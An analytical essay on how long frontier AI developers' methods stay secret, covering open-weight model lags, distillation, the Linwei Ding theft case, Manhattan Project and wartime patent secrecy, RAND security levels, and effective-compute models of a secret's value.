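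The leading companies are close to one another on the same scores. Google took 103 days to pass GPT-5's score with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI passed Gemini 3 Pro by a fraction of a point 23 days later, and Anthropic passed it after 79 days. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the exact number of days means little. The companies were also developing their models at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with rockets in the 1950s, and 23 days is far too short for OpenAI to have seen Google's model and copied it.

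Governments have begun to measure the lag too, mainly because they worry about hackers using open-weight models. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It gave them 70 short hacking tasks and a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

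AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2 and, in hacking, to Claude Opus 4.6. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) placed the model on the Intelligence Index of the company Artificial Analysis. The table shows how much this one model's lag depends on the test.

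| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Earlier model it matched | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding results reported by Z.ai | Claude Opus 4.7 or slightly better | 2 or less |
| Intelligence Index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks, from AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| All hacking tests, from CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| All subjects, from CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6.2 |
| Simulated network attack, from AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

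Developers' own results often seem to give the most flattering estimate of how far behind they are. DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro implied that it was about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI (2026) estimated about eight months.

CAISI treats each model like a student taking an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

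CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales them so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. That 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

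Developers' own figures look better partly because they choose the tests and partly because models can learn from public test questions that end up in their training data. *How far behind are open models* (2026) compares 17 benchmarks, 8 of which keep their questions private. For each benchmark, it measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model doing so. The lag is roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones.

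Some of the difference may have other causes. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host Chinese models, to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. AISI also says that its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. But CAISI, which hosted DeepSeek's model itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, also found a lag of eight months. The private benchmarks are probably closer to the truth.

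The lags on newer tests fall within the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind in hacking as of October 2026. On a test of interpreting pictures of IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

It is unclear whether rivals are catching up. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. CAISI's results also show Chinese models falling further behind, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) points out that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index has stayed roughly constant. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. These studies use different tests and periods, so the apparent trends may reflect the choice of test more than how well companies keep secrets.

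### Why a capability lag is not the life of a secret

A rival that knows exactly how a model works may still lack the computing power to build it. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models therefore lag partly because of a chip shortage, which would remain even if every secret leaked.

Training also takes time, and Epoch AI gives three months as a plausible length for a run. If a rival learned a complete method on the day a model came out and started training immediately, it would still finish three months behind, and further behind if the leader kept improving. A capability lag of four months would then leave about one month for learning the method. In practice, a rival might apply parts of the method to a model it already has, as DeepSeek did with R1, and save much of the training time.

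Distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, has the opposite effect. It can give a rival some of the original model's abilities without revealing how the original developer produced them. A developer whose distilled model is four months behind in abilities may be much further behind in methods. Buck and Anders make this point about open-weight models, many of which they believe were trained partly on the outputs of closed ones.

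Developers also keep models back before releasing them, so the gap between two releases can differ from the lead:

lead = gap between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the rival held its model back

Meta released Llama 3 405B about 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had already held GPT-4 for seven months, so the gap between OpenAI having GPT-4 and Meta having Llama 3 405B was about 23 months, minus however long Meta held its model before release. Some of OpenAI's seven months went into further training and safety tests, so 23 months is probably too high even before subtracting Meta's delay. Buck and Anders think competition has since made companies release models sooner. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was an exception. Anthropic announced test results a month after it started using the model internally, but said it did not plan to release it generally.

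Measured lags also depend on which companies publish their weights. Meta's Llama models used to count as open-weight rivals, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, about five points above the best open-weight model at the time. If Meta had published the weights, the measured lag would have shrunk immediately, but no rival would have learned anything sooner about how OpenAI or Google built their models.

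The averages also leave out any ability that rivals have not yet matched, because nobody can measure the lag until they do. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from comparing Chinese models from 2026 with American ones released by February of that year. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Rivals could take much longer to match those jumps.

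A joint test by AISI and CAISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how large such an open gap can be. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, against 32.2 percent for Kimi K3. The American models gained full control in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. However, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so it had at least part of the ability but could not use it reliably.

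A model that matches a rival's benchmark score may also be less useful as a product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are broadly right, the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 understate how long open-weight developers took to offer customers something comparable.

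### Employees who leave

Employees who change jobs carry methods from one AI developer to another, mostly without leaving a public record. Epoch AI mentions researchers who moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, but argues that people move at least as readily towards the companies with the most computing power. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Leading companies may therefore gain as much know-how from hiring as they lose.

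Most of the leading American developers are in California, where non-compete agreements are generally unenforceable, so a company that loses an engineer to a competitor usually has to rely on trade-secret law. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. The following month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring its staff to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. Even if both allegations are true, OpenAI's models may not have improved any sooner as a result.

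### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Courts have established more about Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). A judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.

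The judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026) quotes his finding that the evidence could not prove that Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government at the time. The seven theft convictions remain, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026) reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

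According to the indictment, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* (2026), Ding copied confidential Google files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software and networking equipment that join thousands of chips into a supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded them to his own computer. Confidential files were therefore outside Google's control for about 19 months while he still worked there.

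Prosecutors also said that Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 said that the company had experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip system and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". That would have been difficult for a new company, which would have needed the chips, a data centre and engineers to make them work. The theft convictions did not require proof that Zhisuan had made any progress, so they do not show that it did.

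Chhabria's descriptions of the theft differ in tone. In the August ruling, he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026). At sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions may be compatible, because the first concerned whether Ding had worked with the Chinese government and the second concerned how serious his crime was. Worryingly, even a disorganised thief may have been able to take files for a year.

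### Copying through the front door

A rival can also learn from a model by paying to use it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to PJ Media's *Chinese Company Releases AI Model That Is Fueling Awe* (2026), Anthropic said Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts for 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic believed Moonshot wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, interpreting images and reasoning through long tasks. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic attributed at least 10 million exchanges to MiniMax.

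These are a company's accusations against its competitors, not court findings, but the alleged copying was large enough that it could have mattered. Epoch AI uses an estimate of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens and Moonshot 34 billion. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

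That transfer worked well when the smaller model was still fairly large. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. A copy with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a rival needs by a factor of several, but not by the factor of ten that separates many Chinese developers from the leaders.

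Other evidence of distillation is harder to interpret. Some researchers look for words and phrases that one model uses unusually often and check whether another model shares them. Judging by this overlap, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on outputs of OpenAI's models to training on outputs of Google's. A writer for Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such comparisons, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

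A rival can distill a model only after getting access to it, so a developer can delay distillation by keeping its best model private or offering it only to selected customers. Distillation also gives the copier little chance of taking the lead. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that a developer usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to build strong reasoning models. A company that relies on distillation alone may therefore struggle, as East Germany did, to develop the next generation itself.

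### Papers and published weights

AI developers deliberately publish many of their advances. DeepMind published its scaling laws and the details of AlphaFold 2, so rivals did not have to steal or rediscover them. DeepSeek invented several techniques that reduce the cost of training or running a model, and it publishes both its models' weights and papers about its methods.

This openness helps the leaders as well as the followers. Epoch AI points out that the largest companies still read the academic literature and can copy good ideas from developers with far less computing power. An American company can therefore adopt DeepSeek's published methods without revealing its own. If the leaders publish less while the companies behind them continue to publish, the leaders could hold a longer lead even if their own secrets leak as fast as before.

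## Can stricter secrecy slow the leaks, and what does it cost?

Strict secrecy can keep a technology out of public view for years, as it did for the American government in the Second World War. It is much less effective against insiders who need the secret for their jobs, and it hinders the holder's own researchers. Nobody has measured how large either effect would be for AI.

### The Manhattan Project's compartments

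General Groves relied mainly on compartmentalisation, giving each person only the part of the secret that their job required. Scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew about their own part of the project but not about work elsewhere, according to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, an article on the early history of Los Alamos. Production workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the enriched uranium and the plutonium, did not know what the material was for.

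*Security and Secrecy* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) describes how the Manhattan Project used coloured badges to show how much each person could know. Construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue, while senior scientists, who generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, wore white. The FBI checked every worker's background, censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

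Groves wanted the same separation inside Los Alamos. Edward Condon, deputy to the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought this would cut the laboratory off from the sites it had to work with. He resigned on 26 April 1943, telling Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Condon had run a large industrial laboratory, and Seidel says Oppenheimer never managed to replace him.

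The following month, Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium where scientists from different parts of the laboratory could discuss technical problems. Groves objected that this was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the work would also understand why they had to keep it secret. Groves allowed the meetings for morale, but banned any discussion of other laboratories or production schedules.

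Klaus Fuchs and at least two other spies at Los Alamos passed on information about the bomb anyway. Even without the colloquium and under Groves's stricter rules, Fuchs would probably have known most of what he gave away, because he helped to design the bomb. The barriers between sites seem to have worked better, since Britain's bomb designers learned much less about making plutonium.

Dividing a secret into compartments limits how much a single leak reveals. Suppose 1,000 people know a secret, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000). If only 100 people know it, the chance falls to about 10 percent. If the secret is instead split into ten parts, each known to a different 100 people, the chance that some part leaks is still 63 percent, but a rival needs a leak from each part to get the whole. The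 calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak and that nobody needs to know more than one part, but Fuchs was more likely to leak than most and needed to know more than one part.

### Eleven thousand secret patent applications

The American government also hid inventions that belonged to private firms. From July 1940, the Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and withhold the patent for as long as it thought necessary. Anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and there was no appeal. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the benefits and drawbacks of these orders.

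The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during World War II, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. In computing and communications, which included radar, it kept between a quarter and a third of applications secret from 1942 to 1944. Such orders are now rare. From 2005 to 2015, the office issued 1,171 among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret. The secret patents received over 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Nearly all the secrecy orders still in force ended on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross therefore measured how secret patents differed from others of the same type and year, and checked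 whether that difference changed between early and late applications. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after the war.

To test whether the inventions stayed secret, he collected 1,143 new words, such as "radar", that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in books or in the text of other patents than words from non-secret ones. In 1945 the use of words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. The orders therefore seem to have kept the inventions out of print, although other wartime security rules probably helped. The test can't show what foreign governments knew, because information stolen by spies would not have been published.

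Secrecy also delayed inventions that built on the secret ones. Among firms without wartime government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than secret patents filed in 1940, relative to similar non-secret patents. The difference came mostly from inventions that followed three or four years after the original, and then it faded, so other inventors seem to have started late rather than missed the ideas for good. Gross found no such effect for firms with government contracts, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions with their suppliers.

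Small firms and firms without government contracts were more likely to stop patenting in a field if the government had kept a large share of their applications in it secret, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. These firms may have kept inventing and protected the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks it more likely that they left the field, because otherwise he would expect large firms to have reacted more strongly than small ones.

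Secrecy probably kept products off the market as well. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference. A secrecy order could also cause a firm to lose patent rights abroad. National Cash Register faced losing its rights in Britain unless it pursued an application there, which the American order forbade.

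Secrecy orders were much easier to impose than to lift. Any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office would release it. One wartime official wrote that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in force. One agency's records list 4,837 orders and note an early release for only 311.

### What makes an AI method easy to lose

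*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, examines what it would take to protect a leading AI developer's methods. It identifies four properties that affect how easily an algorithmic insight can leak.

| Property | Easier to keep | Easier to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code | A trick that someone can explain in a few sentences |
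| Access | Only a small research team knows it | Engineers across the company need it for their work |
| Medium | It is in one closely guarded place | It is also in chats, slides and people's memories |
| Observability | It leaves no trace in the finished model | Users can see it, as when a model reasons before it answers |

Some valuable insights are hard to guard because they are simple. For example, someone could learn the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, by overhearing a phone call.

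Model weights are easier to protect than the methods used to make them, because a company can keep the weights only on its servers. Researchers have to discuss the methods, write them into code and remember them. A stolen method is less useful at first than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers, but the thief can reuse it in every later model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an insight, from phishing to an armed break-in. They took 38 of these from an earlier RAND report on weights. The other six are:

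- getting information from former employees
- coaxing it out of current staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- planting training data that makes a model give secrets away

The consulted experts thought an amateur could carry out several of the 44 attacks, such as using a password that an employee had left exposed. They worried most about people, including staff who say too much at conferences or social events.

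### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it demands of the workplace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One person with a few days and up to $1,000 | Ordinary computer security, such as encryption and two-step logins |
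| 2 | One skilled person with several weeks and $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it; departing staff go through a formal exit procedure |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Compartments with code names and separate confidentiality agreements; no personal devices for research; software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff |
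| 4 | A state agency using 100 people and $10 million for a year | Two people approve access to the most sensitive work; staff report relationships that could expose them to pressure and get approval for foreign travel; guards check people as they leave |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people and $1 billion over several years | Separate shielded buildings; no remote work; staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one; some may have to live on site |

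In their example, a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how well another team's training recipe works with different kinds of data. In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, the summary goes through a channel that records the transfer and alerts the security staff. At level 4, two people must approve it, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked.

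At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her question, two researchers write an answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device. An answer that once took minutes could easily take days, and she would probably ask fewer questions. Oppenheimer held his colloquium to avoid this problem.

The highest levels of security also take years to set up and may require government help, while some insights give a company an advantage for only weeks. A company would therefore have to build the facilities long before it knew which secrets they would protect.

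The evidence behind these levels is the opinion of twenty experts, ten of whom contributed in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Only one was an expert in AI research, so the group was probably better at judging attacks than at judging how much the restrictions would slow researchers. The experts agreed on the basic measures but not on the costly ones. Most of those with a background in intelligence considered protection against electronic eavesdropping essential, while some from ordinary computer security doubted it was worth the money.

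The report does not estimate how often insights leak at any level, so readers cannot use it to calculate how many months of secrecy a company would gain by moving from level 2 to level 4. Even for level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that the system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

### What AI companies have done

AI companies have started to publish less. In early 2023, Google decided to release AI papers only after it had used their findings in its own products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which cites The Washington Post. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019 and was concerned that some of them had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said his company had been wrong to share its research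 so openly, although it still gave academics information to help develop safeguards.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had gone further and was holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. That is a long time in a field where open-weight models trail the best models by three to ten months. But an embargo delays only rivals who would have learned of the method from the paper, and many may hear of it earlier from a colleague or a new recruit.

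Some companies also limit what their staff can know. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted information about its first reasoning model, o1, to approved employees, who had to check that a colleague was in the group before discussing it in shared offices. These restrictions resemble level 2 or 3. Rumours of the project still spread ten months before the release, but they may have revealed little about how the method worked.

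Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind has also used non-compete agreements of up to a year for some staff in Britain. Its competitors in California generally can't do this. There seem to be no public data on whether any of these measures has lengthened a company's lead.

### Openness or restriction?

The gap in later inventions that Gross found is the best evidence that openness speeds up research. Wartime patents are very different from modern AI, but AI researchers also build on each other's work. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI based its GPT models on it. Publishing it helped the field enormously, but it also helped create one of Google's strongest competitors.

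There is less evidence on recruitment. Strict secrecy can drive an important person out of a project, as it did when Condon resigned, but most of his colleagues stayed. Level 5 would have a more direct effect because it would limit some insights to people with security clearance from a single country. An American developer would then have to exclude its foreign researchers from some of its most important work.

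Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes or misconduct. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, congressional leaders agreed to fund the Manhattan Project through secret budgets without legislative oversight, and it eventually cost $2 billion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers from level 2 up. This would help only if staff in separate compartments still knew enough to recognise a problem.

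However, there is good evidence that AI methods are worth guarding. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved, about every eight months, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times as much computing power (2^(12/8)). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point to DeepSeek, which came close to leading American models with about a tenth of the computing power. Its success shows that good methods can make up for a shortage of chips. But DeepSeek developed several of its techniques itself, so its success doesn't show that American secrecy would have stopped it.

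A second argument for restriction is that some methods could be dangerous in the wrong hands. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) warn that malicious groups could use openly released, highly capable models to help make biological weapons, which seem easier to build than to defend against. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some methods for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a small group to use on a model that anybody can download.

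These are predictions rather than records of harm. They make a stronger case for guarding a method that mainly helps with weapons than one that makes all models cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the second question highly contested and take no side.

Very strict secrecy could be dangerous in some circumstances. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which countries hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. In this scenario, security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for governments to see how far their rivals had got.

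A company that cares only about staying ahead also has to consider how much secrecy slows its own research. Suppose stricter rules keep each method secret three months longer but slow the company's research by 10 percent. A rival that only copies would fall three months further behind, while one that does all its own research would gain 1.2 months on the company every year. Most AI developers both copy and do their own research, so the same rules could lengthen the company's lead over one competitor and shorten it over another.

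## How large an AI lead could secrecy sustain?

By the best-known estimate of how fast AI methods improve, keeping methods secret for four months helps a developer about as much as having 1.4 times the computing power. A year of secrecy is equivalent to about three times the computing power. But four months of secrecy probably puts a developer only about two months ahead of an equally well-equipped rival.

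The first two figures come from the same formula. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of *a* every year. A developer whose methods are *L* years ahead of a rival's then gets as much from one chip as the rival gets from *a*^*L* chips. At *a* = 3, a one-year lead gives a factor of 3 and a four-month lead gives 3^(1/3), or about 1.4. At *a* = 6, the factors are 6 and about 1.8. Researchers call the number of chips multiplied by this factor "effective compute".

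L ends only when the rival can use the method, so it should include imitation time as well as the leak lag. The examples below assume that rivals can use a method the day they learn of it, which somewhat understates the value of secrecy.

Extra computing power improves language models less than one might expect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. Ten times the computing power multiplied a model's odds of success by about 2.2. At that rate, a model that scored 50 percent would score 53 percent with 1.4 times the computing power, 59 percent with three times and 69 percent with ten times.

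### How fast do methods improve?

Published estimates of *a* run from about 2 to 60. The best-known, from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), is 3 a year for language models up to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, gets 6 by its main method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025.

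Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these studies. Its author guesses that the figure is 10, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He calculates only 2.2 from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which tested individual improvements by experiment.

| Estimate of *a* | Source | Value of a four-month secret | Value of a one-year secret |
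| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.3× | 2.2× |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 1.4× | 3× |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.8× | 6× |
| 10 | Epoch AI, author's guess | 2.2× | 10× |
| 16 | MIRI, low end | 2.5× | 16× |
| 60 | MIRI, high end | 3.9× | 60× |

The highest estimates probably exaggerate what a secret is worth. They measure how little compute it takes to match an existing model, so they may include savings from distillation, which help followers but not the leader. In an early example from Epoch AI, a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's ability with 3 percent of the training compute.

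Many of the estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which cannot be true if some of them have valuable secrets. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimates much too high or too low. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one published figure.

Some advances do not fit an annual factor. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a 2019 technique that made it practical for models to handle long texts but somewhat reduced their performance, and later techniques that recovered most of the lost performance. A developer that had kept such techniques secret could have sold something its rivals did not offer, and a^L would not have captured that advantage. For ordinary improvements, values of *a* between 3 and 6 seem the most sensible, and the rest of this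 section mostly uses 3.

### From computing power to months

A rival can offset L years of secrecy by using a^L times as many chips as the secret's holder. At a = 3, three times as many chips offset one year of secrecy, and ten times as many offset 25 months. At a = 6, the same multiples offset only 7 and 15 months.

How long a lead lasts also depends on how fast everyone is adding chips. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If *g* is that growth rate and the holder has *k* times as much computing power as its rival, then:

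lead = (L × ln a + ln k) / (ln a + ln g)

With equal computing power (k = 1), a four-month secret gives a lead of 1.6 months at a = 3 and 2.1 months at a = 6. The lead is shorter than the secret because the rival applies its four-month-old methods to today's chips, which are more numerous than those the holder had four months ago.

At a = 3, the formula implies that 41 percent of AI progress comes from better methods, which is consistent with other estimates. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* cites one estimate of 35 percent and an informal one of about 50 percent. At those shares, four months of secrecy would produce a lead of 1.4 to 2 months.

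Now suppose the holder has ten times its rival's computing power, roughly the advantage that leading American companies have over many Chinese ones. It would lead by 10.2 months with no secrets, and a four-month secret would add only 1.6 months. Open-weight models' measured lag of three to ten months could therefore arise even if every method leaked immediately. The formula may overstate the effect of chips, because leading companies use many of their chips to serve customers and rivals can distill their models.

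Secrecy is worth less still if rivals already have some of the advances. If only a fraction *s* of the progress, measured in logarithms, is secret, the factor falls from a^L to a^(sL). With a = 3 and s = one half, a year of secrecy is equivalent to having 1.7 times as much computing power, and four months is equivalent to having 1.2 times as much.

One half may be roughly right for smaller models, because Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress and each company's own techniques contributed about equally to making small models efficient. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last periods they studied, or by about 3.5 a year measured between the midpoints of those periods. For the best models, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to computing power, so little of it could come from secrets.

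They also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same result. This gap is a poor measure of the value of secrets because it also reflects better data, skilled engineering and the use of larger models as teachers. Even within a single company, whose teams presumably know many of the same secrets, some models used computing power about 40 times as efficiently as others.

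*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that larger AI developers could substantially slow a small developer's catch-up by keeping their best methods secret, but would not stop it in the long run unless shared progress ended completely.

### If AI speeds up research

AI systems already do some AI research. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. It is easier to count experiments than to judge their value, and OpenAI warns that such figures are hard to interpret. But if research does become much faster, a developer will make more progress in the time its secrets take to leak.

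If methods improve five times as fast, the annual factor at a = 3 becomes 3^5, or 243. The effect on a secret's value depends on whether leaks speed up too.

| Speed of progress | Time the secret lasts | Value in computing power | Lead over a rival with equal computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As now | 4 months | 1.4× | 1.6 months |
| Five times faster | 4 months | 6.2× | 3.1 months |
| Five times faster | 2 months | 2.5× | 1.5 months |
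| Five times faster | 24 days | 1.4× | 0.6 months |

If secrets last a fifth as long, their value in computing power stays the same, but the lead in calendar time shrinks from about 49 days to 19. The shorter lead would hardly matter to a company that only wants a better model than its competitors, but it would matter to one that hoped to use the time for safety tests, unless the tests had also become faster.

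Leaks probably would not speed up fivefold, because gossip, recruitment and notice periods run at human speed. An engineer who left after two years would take with her ten years' progress at the old pace, but her departure would still be a single leak. Fewer people might also know each secret if AI systems did more of the work.

Rivals may also see less of what the leader has built. Buck and Anders point out that a company confident of a solid lead would feel less pressure to release its models. It could use them internally to speed up its own research, leaving rivals no outputs to study or train on. Buck and Anders also think rivals might stop hearing gossip. Training time would slow rivals too, since a run that takes three months now would still take about three months unless the rival had more chips or a more efficient method.

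Other ways of learning a secret would become faster. Rivals' research would probably accelerate too, so they would rediscover methods sooner. A rival that had heard only a rumour of a method could have AI systems test hundreds of guesses about how it worked. A thief who stole the weights of a model that could do AI research could run copies of it as researchers.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes the theft of such a model as the most frightening possibility. He writes that China could immediately use the stolen model to automate its own research, and that any American lead would vanish. He adds that companies will probably run these models on far more chips than they use for training, and may protect the chips that run them less well.

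Theft would not entirely erase the lead if the thief were short of chips. Each automated researcher needs computing power to run, so a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many. The thief's disadvantage in research would probably be less than tenfold, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, but the leader would still be ahead and could pull away again.

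Leaks would most likely speed up by less than research does. If leaks alone would give a secret a half-life of one year, and rediscovery alone would do the same, together they would give it a half-life of six months. If rediscovery then becomes five times faster and leaks do not change, the half-life falls to two months. At a = 3, a secret that lasts for its half-life would then be worth 2.5 times the computing power, up from 1.7 times.

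Secrecy would matter most if only the leader's research accelerated. After a year at five times the normal pace, the leader's methods would be 243 times as efficient as at the start. Those of a rival that continued at the normal pace and learned nothing from the leader would be three times as efficient, so the leader would be ahead by a factor of 81. If the leader's methods reached the rival after four months, the lead would never exceed a factor of 6.2.

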